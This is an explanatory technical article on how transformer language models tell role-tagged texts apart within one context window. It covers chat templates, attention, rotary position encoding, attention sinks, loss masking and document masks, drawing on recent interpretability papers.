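# How transformers distinguish their own context from other text in a shared window

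## One token stream and one set of weights

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. During a conversation, the sequence contains the developer's instructions, the user's messages, documents, the results of tools such as web search, and the text the model has generated so far. All of this sits in one context window, which is the sequence of tokens the model can read at one time.

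People have less trouble telling their own thoughts from other people's speech, because the two reach them by different routes. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) contrasts this with language models, which receive everything through one channel. A model also processes every token in that channel with the same weights, the numbers it learned in training. Models nevertheless respond differently to a user's request and to their own earlier answer, so something in the sequence must separate the two. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, try to find out what it is.

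### From messages to one sequence

Software outside the model stores a conversation as a list of messages and converts it into tokens. Each message has a role, which is the source the conversation assigns to it. The usual roles are system (standing instructions), user, assistant (the model's replies) and tool. Many recent models also have a role for reasoning, the working that comes before an answer. A chat template, which is a fixed format, joins the messages into one token sequence and surrounds each with role tags, special tokens that open or close a message and name its role. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* describes the result as "still just a sequence of tokens".

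The format for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, for example, reserves token 200006 for the start of a message, 200008 for the switch from header to content and 200007 for the end (OpenAI, 2025). To pass on the question "What is 2 + 2?", the software writes the start token, the word "user", the content token, the question and the end token. It then adds another start token and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there. Hugging Face warns that without this last piece, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

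Training gives tags their meaning. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B derive from the same base model, but their templates mark the user's messages with different tokens, and either model would perform much worse with the other's. A tag also doesn't guarantee who wrote the text it marks. A developer can write the start of a reply in the assistant's turn, such as the opening characters of a data record, and let the model complete it. This text, called a prefill, carries the assistant's tag even though the model didn't generate it.

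### Embeddings, the residual stream and attention

The model first turns each token into a vector by looking up its column in a table called the embedding matrix, which has one column for every entry in the vocabulary. In Llama-3 each column has 4,096 numbers, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026). This vector begins the token's residual stream, the running vector for one token position, which every layer reads and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

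A layer has two parts. Its feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately, and its attention heads carry information from one position to another. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, built attention from three projections. With $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$, a head computes a query, a key and a value:

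$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

One may think of the query as a search term, the key as a label and the value as the content behind the label. The softmax function turns the matches between one query and all available keys into weights that add up to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key vector, and the division keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The head then adds this to the residual stream at position $i$:

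$$W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

Both sums stop at $i$ because of the causal mask, the rule that a position may attend only to itself and earlier positions. Vaswani and colleagues enforced it by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which gives those positions a weight of zero.

Each layer runs many heads in parallel, each with its own four matrices. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head does two separable things. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where it takes information from, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it moves. Either part could produce a difference between speakers. A head might give more weight to tokens from a user, or it might copy information about the role from the tag to the words that follow.

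### The same matrices at every position

None of these matrices is specific to a position or a speaker. They differ between layers and heads, but within a layer the same matrices process a developer's rule, a web page and the model's own last word. Vaswani and colleagues write that the feed-forward network acts on each position "separately and identically".

In some newer designs, different tokens may pass through different weights. *Motif 3* (Motif Technologies, 2026) describes a model with 314 billion weights that has layers with 384 feed-forward blocks, called experts, from which a router selects eight for each token. But the router applies the same rule to each token's vector, whatever its position, and receives no separate information about who wrote the token. Three out of four attention layers in Motif 3 also have a window of only 128 tokens. This limits which earlier tokens a layer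 can use directly, but adds no information about who wrote them.

Because of weight sharing and the causal mask, the state at position $i$ in any layer depends only on tokens 1 to $i$. If two sequences agree up to token $i$, their states up to that point are also the same, whatever comes afterwards. This also reduces the computation needed for generation. Later tokens cannot change earlier keys and values, so the software stores them in a key-value cache and computes only the new token's query, key and value before that token attends to the stored ones.

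To generate a token, the model outputs a probability distribution, and the software samples one token from it and appends that token to the sequence. The model then embeds the token with the same column of the embedding matrix it would use if a user had typed it. Krishnamurthy describes the new cache as a deterministic function of the old cache and the new token, so generation leaves no separate record of who chose the token. The user's prompt, in Krishnamurthy's words, "has no special status once generation starts". If a model generates "Paris" after some prefix, and in a second run somebody pastes "Paris" after the same prefix, the two caches are equal apart from rounding, and so is every later prediction.

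A model may still be able to infer who wrote a passage, but only from the tokens themselves. In practice, the prefixes are seldom identical. Under OpenAI's rules for gpt-oss, the software replaces the stop token at the end of a reply with an ordinary end token when it stores the reply. Before the next turn begins, it should also generally drop the reasoning that led to a final answer, but keep reasoning that led to a tool call. On the next turn, the model's own answer therefore follows a different prefix from the one it was generated from, and the software has to compute new states for the same words.

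### Why order needs a signal

A role tag helps only if the model can tell which words come after it. Attention alone does not provide this information. In the formulas above, $i$ and $j$ are only labels, and without the mask, nothing in the result depends on token order.

Take "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", with one token per word, and let every position attend to all three. Suppose the query of "bites" gives exponentiated scores of 2 for "dog", 1 for "bites" and 1 for "man". The weights are then ½, ¼ and ¼, and the head's output at "bites", before the final matrix, is

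$$\tfrac{1}{2} v_{\text{dog}} + \tfrac{1}{4} v_{\text{bites}} + \tfrac{1}{4} v_{\text{man}}$$

In the second sentence the scores and the values are the same, and only the order of addition changes. The same goes for "dog" and "man". Each word leaves the layer with the same vector in both sentences, so the next layer starts from the same set of vectors, and so on to the top. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) uses this induction to prove the general theorem that reordering the input of such a model only reorders its outputs. The model therefore could not represent who bit whom or which message followed which tag.

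The causal mask removes the symmetry, as *Transformer Dissection* (2019) observed. With the mask, "bites" attends to "dog" and itself in "dog bites man", and to "man" and itself in "man bites dog". But one masked layer still can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "bites dog man" at the last position. The final word collects a weighted sum over the same three tokens in both, so a one-layer model predicts the same fourth token. *Position Coupling* (2024) proves this result in general for one-layer models without position signals. A second layer can distinguish the two sequences, because after the first layer the vector at "bites" mixes "dog" and "bites" in "dog bites man" but holds only "bites" in "bites dog man", and attention from "man" can pick up that difference. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (2025) uses the same swap of the first two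 tokens to show that deeper causal models are sensitive to order. Most designs add an explicit position signal anyway. Motif 3, for example, uses rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position.

### One sentence under two roles

Suppose a user writes "The shop closes at six", and the same sentence appears in an assistant message in another conversation. The token IDs, embeddings and weight matrices are the same in both cases, so any difference in how the model processes the sentence must come from the surrounding context.

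The most obvious difference is in the preceding tokens. In the gpt-oss format, the header contains the word "user" in one case and "assistant" in the other, and every word of the sentence can attend to it. If a head's queries match the key of the role word, the head can copy a value from there into the residual streams of "shop", "closes" and "six", so a single token can mark a whole message. The architecture doesn't require any head to do this. The rest of the earlier text also differs, since an answer normally follows a question.

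The sentence's position usually changes too. A reply comes after the message it answers, and in the gpt-oss format the header of a final answer has extra tokens that name its channel, so the sentence starts later even when the earlier conversation is the same.

A subtler difference is how well the text fits the model's earlier predictions. By the time "six" arrives, the model has computed a probability distribution for the word after "The shop closes at". If it gave "six" a probability of 0.6, the usual measure of surprise, $-\ln p$, is about 0.5. If it strongly expected "noon" and gave "six" a probability of 0.001, the surprise is about 6.9. Text sampled from the model tends to score low on this measure, and text from someone else often scores higher. The model could in principle make this comparison, because the position of "six" can attend to the previous position, where the prediction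 was made. Whether models do so bears on how they recognise their own output. The comparison can never be conclusive, because a user may type exactly what the model would have written.

All of these differences depend only on the tokens up to and including the sentence, and in ordinary chats they occur together. So to measure the effect of the tag, an experimenter has to change only the role word and keep the sentence, its position and the earlier conversation fixed.

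### Which tokens the training loss counts

The architecture treats all speakers alike, but training usually does not. In pretraining the model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text, and the loss counts every token, whoever wrote it:

$$L_{\text{pre}} = -\sum_t \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

Supervised fine-tuning, the stage that trains the model on example conversations, commonly multiplies each term by a factor $m_{t+1}$, which is 1 if token $t+1$ belongs to the assistant and 0 otherwise:

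$$L_{\text{fine}} = -\frac{1}{\sum_t m_{t+1}} \sum_t m_{t+1} \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) gives both losses for a recurrent variant of the architecture and clarifies that the factor only removes terms from the loss. User, system and tool tokens still affect the states that the assistant's tokens depend on, and the training signal flows back through those states. The same is true of ordinary transformers.

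Motif Technologies trained Motif 3 with an assistant-only loss, and Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a fine-tuning tool, offers it as a setting for conversations. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains why the loss for agent models should exclude tool results. A model that learns to predict these results also learns to invent them, making up prices and confirmation pages, while the loss falls smoothly and hides the problem. The paper also describes a bug in Qwen3.5, an open model family. Its chat template lacks the markers that training software uses to find the assistant's tokens, so an assistant-only loss may count no tokens, without warning.

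The practice is not universal, so how differently training treats the speakers depends on the recipe. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the loss covers every token of chat-formatted records, including the user's prompts. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports that, in tests on five models, the best results came from combining a low-to-moderate loss weight on prompt tokens with a moderate-to-high one on response tokens.

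When the loss skips user tokens, fine-tuning trains the state at an assistant token to predict the next token, while the state at a user token affects the loss only through later positions that read from it. Ye and colleagues therefore describe the split between user and assistant as one between comprehension and generation. Because the same matrices handle both, training can favor computation that depends on the role. The model has to infer that role from the tokens, since the factor $m$ is part of the loss and not an input. It is less certain how much the states diverge, because fine-tuning starts from weights that pretraining has already adapted to prediction at every position. Ye and colleagues list the contrast between the two kinds of token as a topic for future study.

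### Probes, activation patching and steering

Researchers can test whether a model's states carry the source of a text by training a probe on its activations, the vectors that its layers produce during a run. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a property from these vectors. Ye and colleagues took neutral snippets from web pages, wrapped each one in every role tag in turn, and trained a linear probe to identify the tag from the mid-layer activations of the snippet's tokens. Because the wording is identical under every tag, the probe cannot use it to tell the tags apart. A probe trained on real conversations could have scored well by detecting that users ask questions.

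Another danger is that probes memorise their training data. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, guarded against this by training their probes of token position only on the digits 5 to 9 and testing them only on 0 to 4.

A successful probe proves that a classifier can extract the information, but not that the model uses it. Failure is also ambiguous, because a linear probe may miss information that a more flexible one would find. A flexible probe, such as the four-layer network of Zuo and colleagues, may do part of the computation itself. Probes can still produce surprising findings, such as Ye and colleagues' result that writing style can outweigh the tag.

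Activation patching tests for causes by replacing an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. For the sentence about the shop, a researcher could run the model on two conversations that differ only in the role word, asking in each who mentioned the closing time. The researcher would then copy the vector at "six" in some layer from the user run into the assistant run and let the assistant run finish. If the answer changes from the assistant to the user, the difference between the two vectors is enough to change the answer. The test does not reveal what that difference consists of, because the patch transfers everything that distinguishes the two runs at that point. If the answer stays the same, the vector may still matter, since later tokens can get the same information by attending directly to the role word.

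Steering adds a chosen vector $u$ to the activations, so that $x_i$ becomes $x_i + \alpha u$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. This suits the residual stream because every layer already writes to it by addition. One way to obtain $u$ is to subtract the average activation under the user tag from the average under the assistant tag. If adding $u$ makes the model attribute a user's sentence to itself, the direction can influence the model's behaviour, but the model may not rely on it in normal operation. A large $\alpha$ can push the activations to values that no actual text would produce, and that alone may change the behaviour. Careful experimenters therefore repeat the test with random vectors of the same length and report the strength at which the effect appears.

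## How position enters the computation

Like Motif 3, the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families of open models all use rotary position encoding (RoPE), the usual position signal today.

### Rotating queries and keys

RoPE divides every query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position $i$ it turns the arrow by the angle $i\theta$, where $\theta$ is a fixed step per token. With $R(\phi)$ for a rotation by the angle $\phi$, one pair contributes this much to the score between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$:

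$$(R(i\theta)\,q_i)\cdot(R(j\theta)\,k_j) = q_i^\top R((j-i)\theta)\,k_j$$

The dot product of two vectors depends only on their lengths and the angle between them. Rotating both vectors by the same amount changes neither the lengths nor the angle, so the rotation affects the dot product only through the offset between the two tokens.

Suppose RoPE rotates vectors by 0.5 radians per position, and the query and key are both (1, 0) before rotation. For a query at position 5 and a key at position 4, RoPE rotates the query by 2.5 radians and the key by 2.0, so the score is cos 0.5, or about 0.88. If the key is at position 2 instead, the angle between the vectors is 1.5 radians and the score falls to cos 1.5, or about 0.07. Moving both tokens 100 positions later rotates each vector by another 50 radians and changes neither score.

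A single pair of coordinates can't identify an offset, because its rotation repeats. At 0.5 radians per token, the score at offset 13 is cos 6.5, about 0.98, which is higher than at offset 1. Real models therefore combine many pairs that rotate at different speeds. In the standard setting, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and completes a circle in about six tokens, while the slowest turns by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token and takes about 63,000 tokens. RoPE does not rotate the values, so it affects where a head attends but adds no position information to what the head copies.

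RoPE doesn't always make attention fade with distance, though the example may suggest that it does, and its inventors gave this fading as a reason for the design. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the fading depends on queries and keys that already point the same way. If both are random, the average score is zero at every distance. The paper also proved that for any query and any distance, some key's score peaks at exactly that distance. Much later research builds on its study of how Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, uses its different rotation speeds.

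### How absolute position gets in

Trained models distinguish a pair of tokens at positions 5 and 4 from the same pair at positions 105 and 104, even though a head should treat the two pairs identically under this design. One reason is the causal mask, which makes the number of tokens a head averages over depend on position.

If an attention head gives equal weight to every token it can attend to, and the first token has the value 1 while all others have the value 0, the head outputs $1/n$ at the $n$-th token. A feed-forward network could turn that number into a position. This depends on the causal mask, which limits the average at the $n$-th token to the first $n$ values. Without it, every token in a text of $N$ tokens would receive the same $1/N$. The signal weakens quickly, though, dropping by 0.009 between the tenth token and the eleventh but by only about a millionth between the thousandth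 and the next. Kazemnejad and colleagues had proved that a model can in principle recover absolute position from the mask. Barbero and colleagues object that the proof relies on a general theorem about what neural networks can approximate, which they consider a practical limitation.

The first token provides a second route. It can attend only to itself, so its state in every layer depends only on its own embedding. This makes it a fixed reference point, and because it is at position 0, a later token's offset from it is that token's absolute position. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) use the first token this way in a proof in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*. If the rotations repeat exactly after a whole number of tokens, a head can use the difference between its own angle and the first token's to compute, for example, whether its position is even. Their best small model with such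 rotations, trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, recognised strings of even length without error up to 500 symbols. Standard RoPE never repeats exactly, and models that used it did not generalise perfectly at any rotation speed they tried.

### Measuring the two sources

In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They ran 64 256-token Wikipedia passages through the models and predicted every head's attention scores from the offset alone, with a free parameter for each offset. Then they added the positions of the query and the key as predictors. The gain in explained variance, $\Delta R^2$, measures how much the scores depend on absolute position.

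The average gain was small, about 0.014 in Llama-3.2-3B, but it was concentrated at the start of the text, falling from 0.30 for queries at the first five positions to 0.016 for positions 25 to 49. The $1/n$ example behaves similarly, since each additional token matters less as the text grows. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B gave nearly the same average on random tokens as on real text, so the effect doesn't depend on what the passage is about.

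To separate the two sources, Ruscio and colleagues removed the causal mask without retraining the models, so that every position could attend to the whole text. They attribute whatever disappears to the mask, and whatever remains to position information in the residual stream. The remaining share depends heavily on how one averages it:

| Share of $\Delta R^2$ that remains without the mask | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Mistral-7B |
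|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all heads | 35% | 9% | 12% |
| Queries at the first five positions | 39% | 20% | 51% |
| Average of the shares in each layer | 62% | 21% | 66% |

In Qwen the mask accounts for most of the effect in all three averages. In Mistral its share ranges from about a third to almost nine tenths, so the paper's ranking of architectures, which puts Mistral's residual-stream share highest, holds for only two of the three. The method also assumes that the total effect is the sum of the two parts, and it runs the models in a condition that was absent from their training. The paper defines $\Delta R^2$ on scores before the softmax, whereas the mask changes the sum that the softmax divides by. The mask can therefore affect these scores only through the outputs of earlier layers.

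The dependence on absolute position rose to between two and three times its usual level when Ruscio and colleagues switched off RoPE's rotation or scrambled its frequencies, so the rotation itself is not the source. The residual stream evidently carries position information that RoPE partly obscures. Within the Llama family, the total effect stayed about the same from 1 billion to 8 billion weights, but the share that remained without the mask grew from 18% to 36%.

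Attempts to locate this information in a single part of the model failed. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the direction in the residual stream that best predicts position lowered the effect by 3%. Switching off the 52 heads that attend most to the first token lowered it by 8%, and switching off 52 random heads lowered it by 17%. The information seems to be spread over many directions and heads. Ruscio and colleagues did not link it to any particular change in the models' output.

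### The first token and attention sinks

In Llama and Mistral models, the software always puts the same beginning-of-sequence token in front of the text. Ruscio and colleagues compared eight prompts and found that this token's state was the same for all of them at every layer they measured, as the mask requires. Its vector was also about 14 times as long as those in the middle of the text.

They then tested how much of the residual-stream part comes from this token. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the token's embedding with a random token's reduced that part by 40% at the first five positions. Replacing the token's state in layer 11 with an average state from the middle of the text reduced it by 22%. Doing the same in every layer raised it by 28%, which Ruscio and colleagues attribute to differences between prompts that the replacement introduced. They did not identify where the other 60% comes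 from. The tests also ran without the causal mask, so the first token could attend to all the others, and the results are only indirect evidence about how the model normally works.

Many heads give a large share of their attention to the first token even when it contains nothing useful. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the beginning-of-sequence token to position 8, the sink moved with it. In Llama-3.2-1B, the head that attended most to the moved token gave it 92% of its attention on average. They conclude that a sink belongs to a token, not a position. But being first also seems to matter, because position 0 still attracted 59% in the same test, and Qwen, whose software adds no special token, formed a sink there too.

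Sinks don't appear to gather information about the text. At the most-attended positions in Qwen, a probe identified the passage's topic 22% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four topics. The heads do pass on the identity of the first token, which explained 91% and 86% of the variation along the main direction of the output in two of Qwen's heads. In a chat format that always begins with the same token, this signal is the same in every conversation, so it can't help identify a speaker.

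Slow rotations help explain how a sink can attract attention from any distance. Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, examined a head in Phi-1, a small language model. One pair of the head's dimensions turns by less than half a circle over the full 2,048-token context. The keys of ordinary tokens pointed away from the average query throughout, which lowered their scores. Only two keys out of more than 800 pointed the other way. They belonged to the end-of-text marker at the start and the first line break, at position 204, and both tokens became sinks.

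Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, give a reason that has to do with depth. Consider three tokens and heads that attend equally to everything they can see. After one layer, the first token makes up a third of the third token's average. After two layers its share is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{11}{18} \approx 0.61$$

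because the second token passes on what it took from the first, and the third token also reads its own earlier average. Wu and colleagues prove that the share approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. Their proof omits the addition by which the residual stream preserves each token's own vector, so it describes a tendency and not what an ordinary model reaches. RoPE can pull attention back towards nearby tokens. In their experiments with small networks, however, more layers strengthened the preference for early tokens with every position encoding they tried.

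### Whether the mask alone gives usable position

Researchers disagree about what a model without position encoding can learn from the mask. Wu and colleagues argue that the mask supplies only a bias towards the start. They trained two-layer networks on sequences of eight labeled items, followed by a query item whose label the network had to find. In the training data, the correct answer was always in first or last place, with equal probability. Networks with RoPE, or with an encoding that adds sine and cosine waves to the embeddings, learned to favor both places, while networks with only the mask learned to favor only the first. Wu and colleagues reason that the mask-only networks should have learned to favor both if the mask worked like a position encoding.

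Zuo and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion from the similarity of neighboring states. Under the mask, two adjacent tokens average over almost the same set. If the values are perpendicular vectors of equal length and the weights are uniform, the cosine similarity between the averages at positions $m$ and $n$, counting from 1, with $m<n$, is

$$\frac{1/n}{\sqrt{1/m}\,\sqrt{1/n}} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}$$

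The fourth token then has a similarity of 0.89 with the fifth and 0.71 with the eighth. A model could in principle use this difference to reconstruct order. In untrained six-layer networks, the nearer of two earlier tokens had the more similar vector about half the time in the embeddings and at least 97% of the time after one masked layer. After training, this fell to between 76% and 85% in the last layer, depending on the task.

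An older account by Chi and colleagues relies on the variance within each vector, which tends to shrink as a token averages over more predecessors. Zuo and colleagues found that this ordering survives training less well, dropping to between 43% and 85% in the last layer. Their probes also predicted position better from similarity than from variance in almost all layers. They do not claim that either measure explains everything the networks can do.

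The networks in Zuo and colleagues' study learned tasks such as reversing a number of up to 16 digits, mostly with more than 90% accuracy. A preference for early tokens would not be enough for that, so the mask must have given these networks usable information about position. However, their inputs had no more than about 22 tokens. Wu and colleagues' network failed to learn a preference for the last place, but this is weak evidence about full transformers because the network was much simpler. It had one head per layer and no feed-forward network between the attention layers that could convert a signal like $1/n$.

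Length probably explains much of the disagreement. According to the theory that Jerad and colleagues build on, a model with limited numerical precision and no position encoding can check whether a symbol occurred anywhere earlier, but it cannot, for texts of every length, check whether the symbol is at the immediately preceding position. After training on strings of up to 40 symbols, models without an encoding could tell without error whether a string began with a certain symbol, up to a length of 470 on average. Models with standard RoPE reached lengths between 147 and 403, depending on the range of rotation speeds. When the models had to check the last symbol instead, those with RoPE did better in six of seven settings. The mask can thus help a model identify precise positions in short texts, but in long texts it mainly favors the beginning.

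### Attention to a fixed distance

RoPE also lets a head attend to a fixed distance whatever the words are. In the example with a step of 0.5, if the query starts 0.5 radians behind the key, the score becomes $\cos(0.5(i-j)-0.5)$, which is 1 for the previous token and 0.88 for the tokens on either side of it. With a step of 1 radian and a matching starting angle, those two tokens score only 0.54. Longer query and key vectors multiply the difference, and the softmax then puts nearly all the weight on the previous token.

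Barbero and colleagues found heads of this kind in Gemma 7B, including one in the first layer that attends to the previous token. Queries and keys were largest in the slow pairs when averaged over all heads, but these position heads relied on the fast pairs. In Phi-1, Jonasson found that where the fastest pair had large keys, the average query and key were about 1 radian apart, which is the angle needed to favor the previous token.

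In an attention grid with a row for each query and a column for each key, attention at a constant offset forms a diagonal line, or slash. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, counted a head as a slash head if it gave at least 10% of its attention, on average, to the token a fixed number of places back. Using 500 prompts cut to 6,000 tokens, they found such heads for offsets from 0 to 4 in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Most of these heads kept more than half of that average attention on random tokens, so they don't need meaningful text.

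The reason is that the queries or keys of a slash head, before rotation, are almost the same for every token. In each model, a single direction accounted for more than 90% of the squared length of either the queries or the keys, on average over the slash heads. With the content nearly constant, the score reduces to a sum of waves:

$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_{\ell} A_\ell \cos(\theta_\ell (i-j) + \varphi_\ell)$$

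The strengths $A_\ell$ and starting angles $\varphi_\ell$ hardly vary between tokens, so the score peaks at the offset where the waves line up. Cheng and colleagues tested this by leaving about a tenth of the pairs unrotated. The slash scores fell most when the unrotated pairs were fast ones, less when they were medium and least when they were slow.

A RoPE head that looks back a fixed number of tokens works reliably only up to a certain context length. If it uses a single rotation of 1 radian per token, a head aimed at the previous token gives almost the same score to the token 45 places back, because the extra 44 radians are nearly seven full circles. Jerad and colleagues prove that a head with standard RoPE can look back a fixed number of tokens as long as its target's score exceeds every other token's by more than the rounding error.

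### Heads that follow position and heads that follow content

Slow rotations suit matching by content. Over a few hundred tokens the slowest pairs barely turn, so a key that matches a query keeps nearly the same score anywhere in that range. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) formally define positional and symbolic behavior. A head acts positionally on an input if shuffling the keys leaves the score at each position unchanged, and symbolically if each score moves with its key. They prove that a head can do both only if all of its scores are equal. More generally, the variance of the scores cannot exceed the average squared deviation from purely positional behavior plus the average squared deviation from purely symbolic behavior.

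One experiment measured how much the attention of heads in trained models depends on position and how much on content. The prompt contained 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red" and ended with a question about one person. Two blocks of the prompt were swapped, and each head's attention was compared before and after. Suppose a head gives the first block attention of 0.8 and the second 0.2. If the first position still receives 0.8 after the swap, the head's positional score for that pair is 1 and its symbolic score is 0.47. If the 0.8 moves with the text, the scores are reversed. A head that gives both blocks equal attention gets 1 on both scores.

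In Gemma-2-2b, heads in early layers tended to be positional and heads in late layers symbolic. When Urrutia and colleagues split the heads by rotation speed, slowly rotating pairs of dimensions behaved symbolically and faster ones positionally. The fastest pairs scored high on both measures, which means their attention was nearly uniform. This seems to conflict with the previous-token heads in Gemma 7B, which use exactly those speeds. Averaging over blocks may explain part of the difference, because a pair that completes a circle every six tokens largely cancels out over a statement of about that length.

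Urrutia and colleagues also controlled the speeds directly by training networks with one layer, one head and a single rotation speed. A position task asked for the symbol at a given position, and a content task asked for the number attached to a given symbol. Networks with slow rotation failed the position task, and networks with fast rotation failed the content task. In these failures, accuracy on the position task was lowest when the answer was in the middle of the prompt, while accuracy on the content task was highest there.

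In a third task, the network had to give the number attached to the last occurrence of a repeated symbol, which requires both abilities. A network with a single rotation speed could not do this, but one with an unrotated pair and a rotating pair could, as long as the rotation was not too fast. Matching a word to the role tag of its own message is a similar problem, because the model must use content to recognise role tags and position to favour the latest one over those of earlier messages.

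*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) measures a head's ability to use position without running the model. The method splits the matrix that produces the head's attention scores into the part that applies at offset zero and the change that rotation causes at larger offsets. The measure, $\rho$, is the squared size of the change divided by the squared size of the offset-zero part, averaged over offsets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If $\rho$ is zero, the head's scores are the same at all the offsets tested. A high $\rho$ means the head could respond to position, though it may not do so on a given text.

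Bento compared $\rho$ with how strongly each head acts as an induction head, a type of head that continues repeated sequences. If "Ms Okafor" has appeared once and "Ms" appears again, an induction head helps predict "Okafor". In four models with between 135 million and 7 billion weights, stronger induction heads had lower $\rho$, with rank correlations from −0.55 to −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads in each model all ranked in the lowest 30% for $\rho$.

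Induction heads still depend on position indirectly. As Cheng and colleagues explain, a previous-token head first copies information about "Ms" into the state at "Okafor". This records the order of the two tokens as content, so at the second "Ms" the induction head can search for a token that followed "Ms", however far back it is.

Neither RoPE's rotation nor the causal mask depends on who wrote a token. If a user's message in one conversation and a web page in another both occupy positions 40 to 60, RoPE turns their queries and keys by the same angles, and the mask lets them attend to the same earlier positions. Positions give only order and distance, but they can become associated with a source through the layout of the text or through training. For example, system instructions usually come first, so a model may learn to treat early text as system text. Developers can also use position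 offsets to keep parallel writers apart, and a model can use the order of people and objects in a text to keep track of them.

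## Keeping several texts apart with masks, separators and position offsets

Models already encounter unrelated texts in one sequence during pretraining. Training sequences have a fixed length, such as 2,048 tokens, and most documents are shorter. Filling the remaining space with empty tokens would waste computation. As Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, developers usually join documents end to end, often with a special token after each one, and cut the result into sequences of the right length. This practice, known as packing, may put a recipe directly after a cricket report. Under the ordinary causal mask, every token of the recipe can then attend to the report.

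### The document mask

A stricter mask prevents this. With $d(i)$ for the document that contains token $i$, a document mask allows attention from position $i$ to position $j$ where $M_{ij}$ is 1:

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j \le i \text{ and } d(i) = d(j) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the report reads "Rain stopped play" and the recipe reads "Add two eggs", with one token per word. Each row shows which words the word on the left can attend to:

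| | Rain | stopped | play | Add | two | eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stopped | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| play | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| eggs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ones form two blocks along the diagonal, so researchers call this kind of mask block-diagonal. The causal mask alone would also have ones in the nine cells at the bottom left, which pair recipe tokens with report tokens.

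As with the causal mask, forbidden tokens get an attention weight of exactly zero. The same mask applies in every layer, so nothing from the report can reach the recipe indirectly either. Under RoPE, the recipe's later position makes no difference, because the offsets between its tokens are the same as if it stood alone. Apart from rounding, the model computes the same states for "Add two eggs" as it would without the report.

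A separator token is much weaker, because the architecture gives it no special effect. The model has to learn from examples that the text before a separator seldom helps to predict the text after it. The model can also mark only the new text, because it computes the states of "Rain stopped play" before it reads the separator. "Add", "two" and "eggs" can each copy information from the separator, and later words of the recipe can then attend more to keys that contain it. If the sequence holds several documents, every document after the first can carry such a mark, so the model must also work out which separator came last.

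### How far attention crosses a separator

In *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024) measured how well models learn this. They trained models with 1.3 billion weights, small by today's standards, on 150 billion tokens. Three versions used the ordinary causal mask with a separator after each document. They differed only in whether each sequence combined random documents, documents from the same source (such as Wikipedia or GitHub), or documents with similar wording. A fourth version used a document mask.

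The test placed two unrelated documents in one sequence with a separator between them. The first had 256 tokens. For the $p$-th token of the second document, the "distraction proportion" in layer $l$ is the share of attention that goes to the first document:

$$D_l(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{256} a^l_{p,i}$$

where $a^l_{p,i}$ is the attention weight on token $i$, averaged over the layer's heads. The proportion fell as the second document went on, but its average over all layers was still 45% to 52% up to the 256th token. At that point the two documents are equally long, so a head that ignored the separator and spread its attention evenly would score 50%.

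The distraction proportion may overstate how much the first document affects the second. The first token in the sequence belongs to the first document, and many heads use that token as an attention sink. A head that gives this token 60% of its attention has a distraction proportion of at least 60%, even if the head takes nothing from the document's content.

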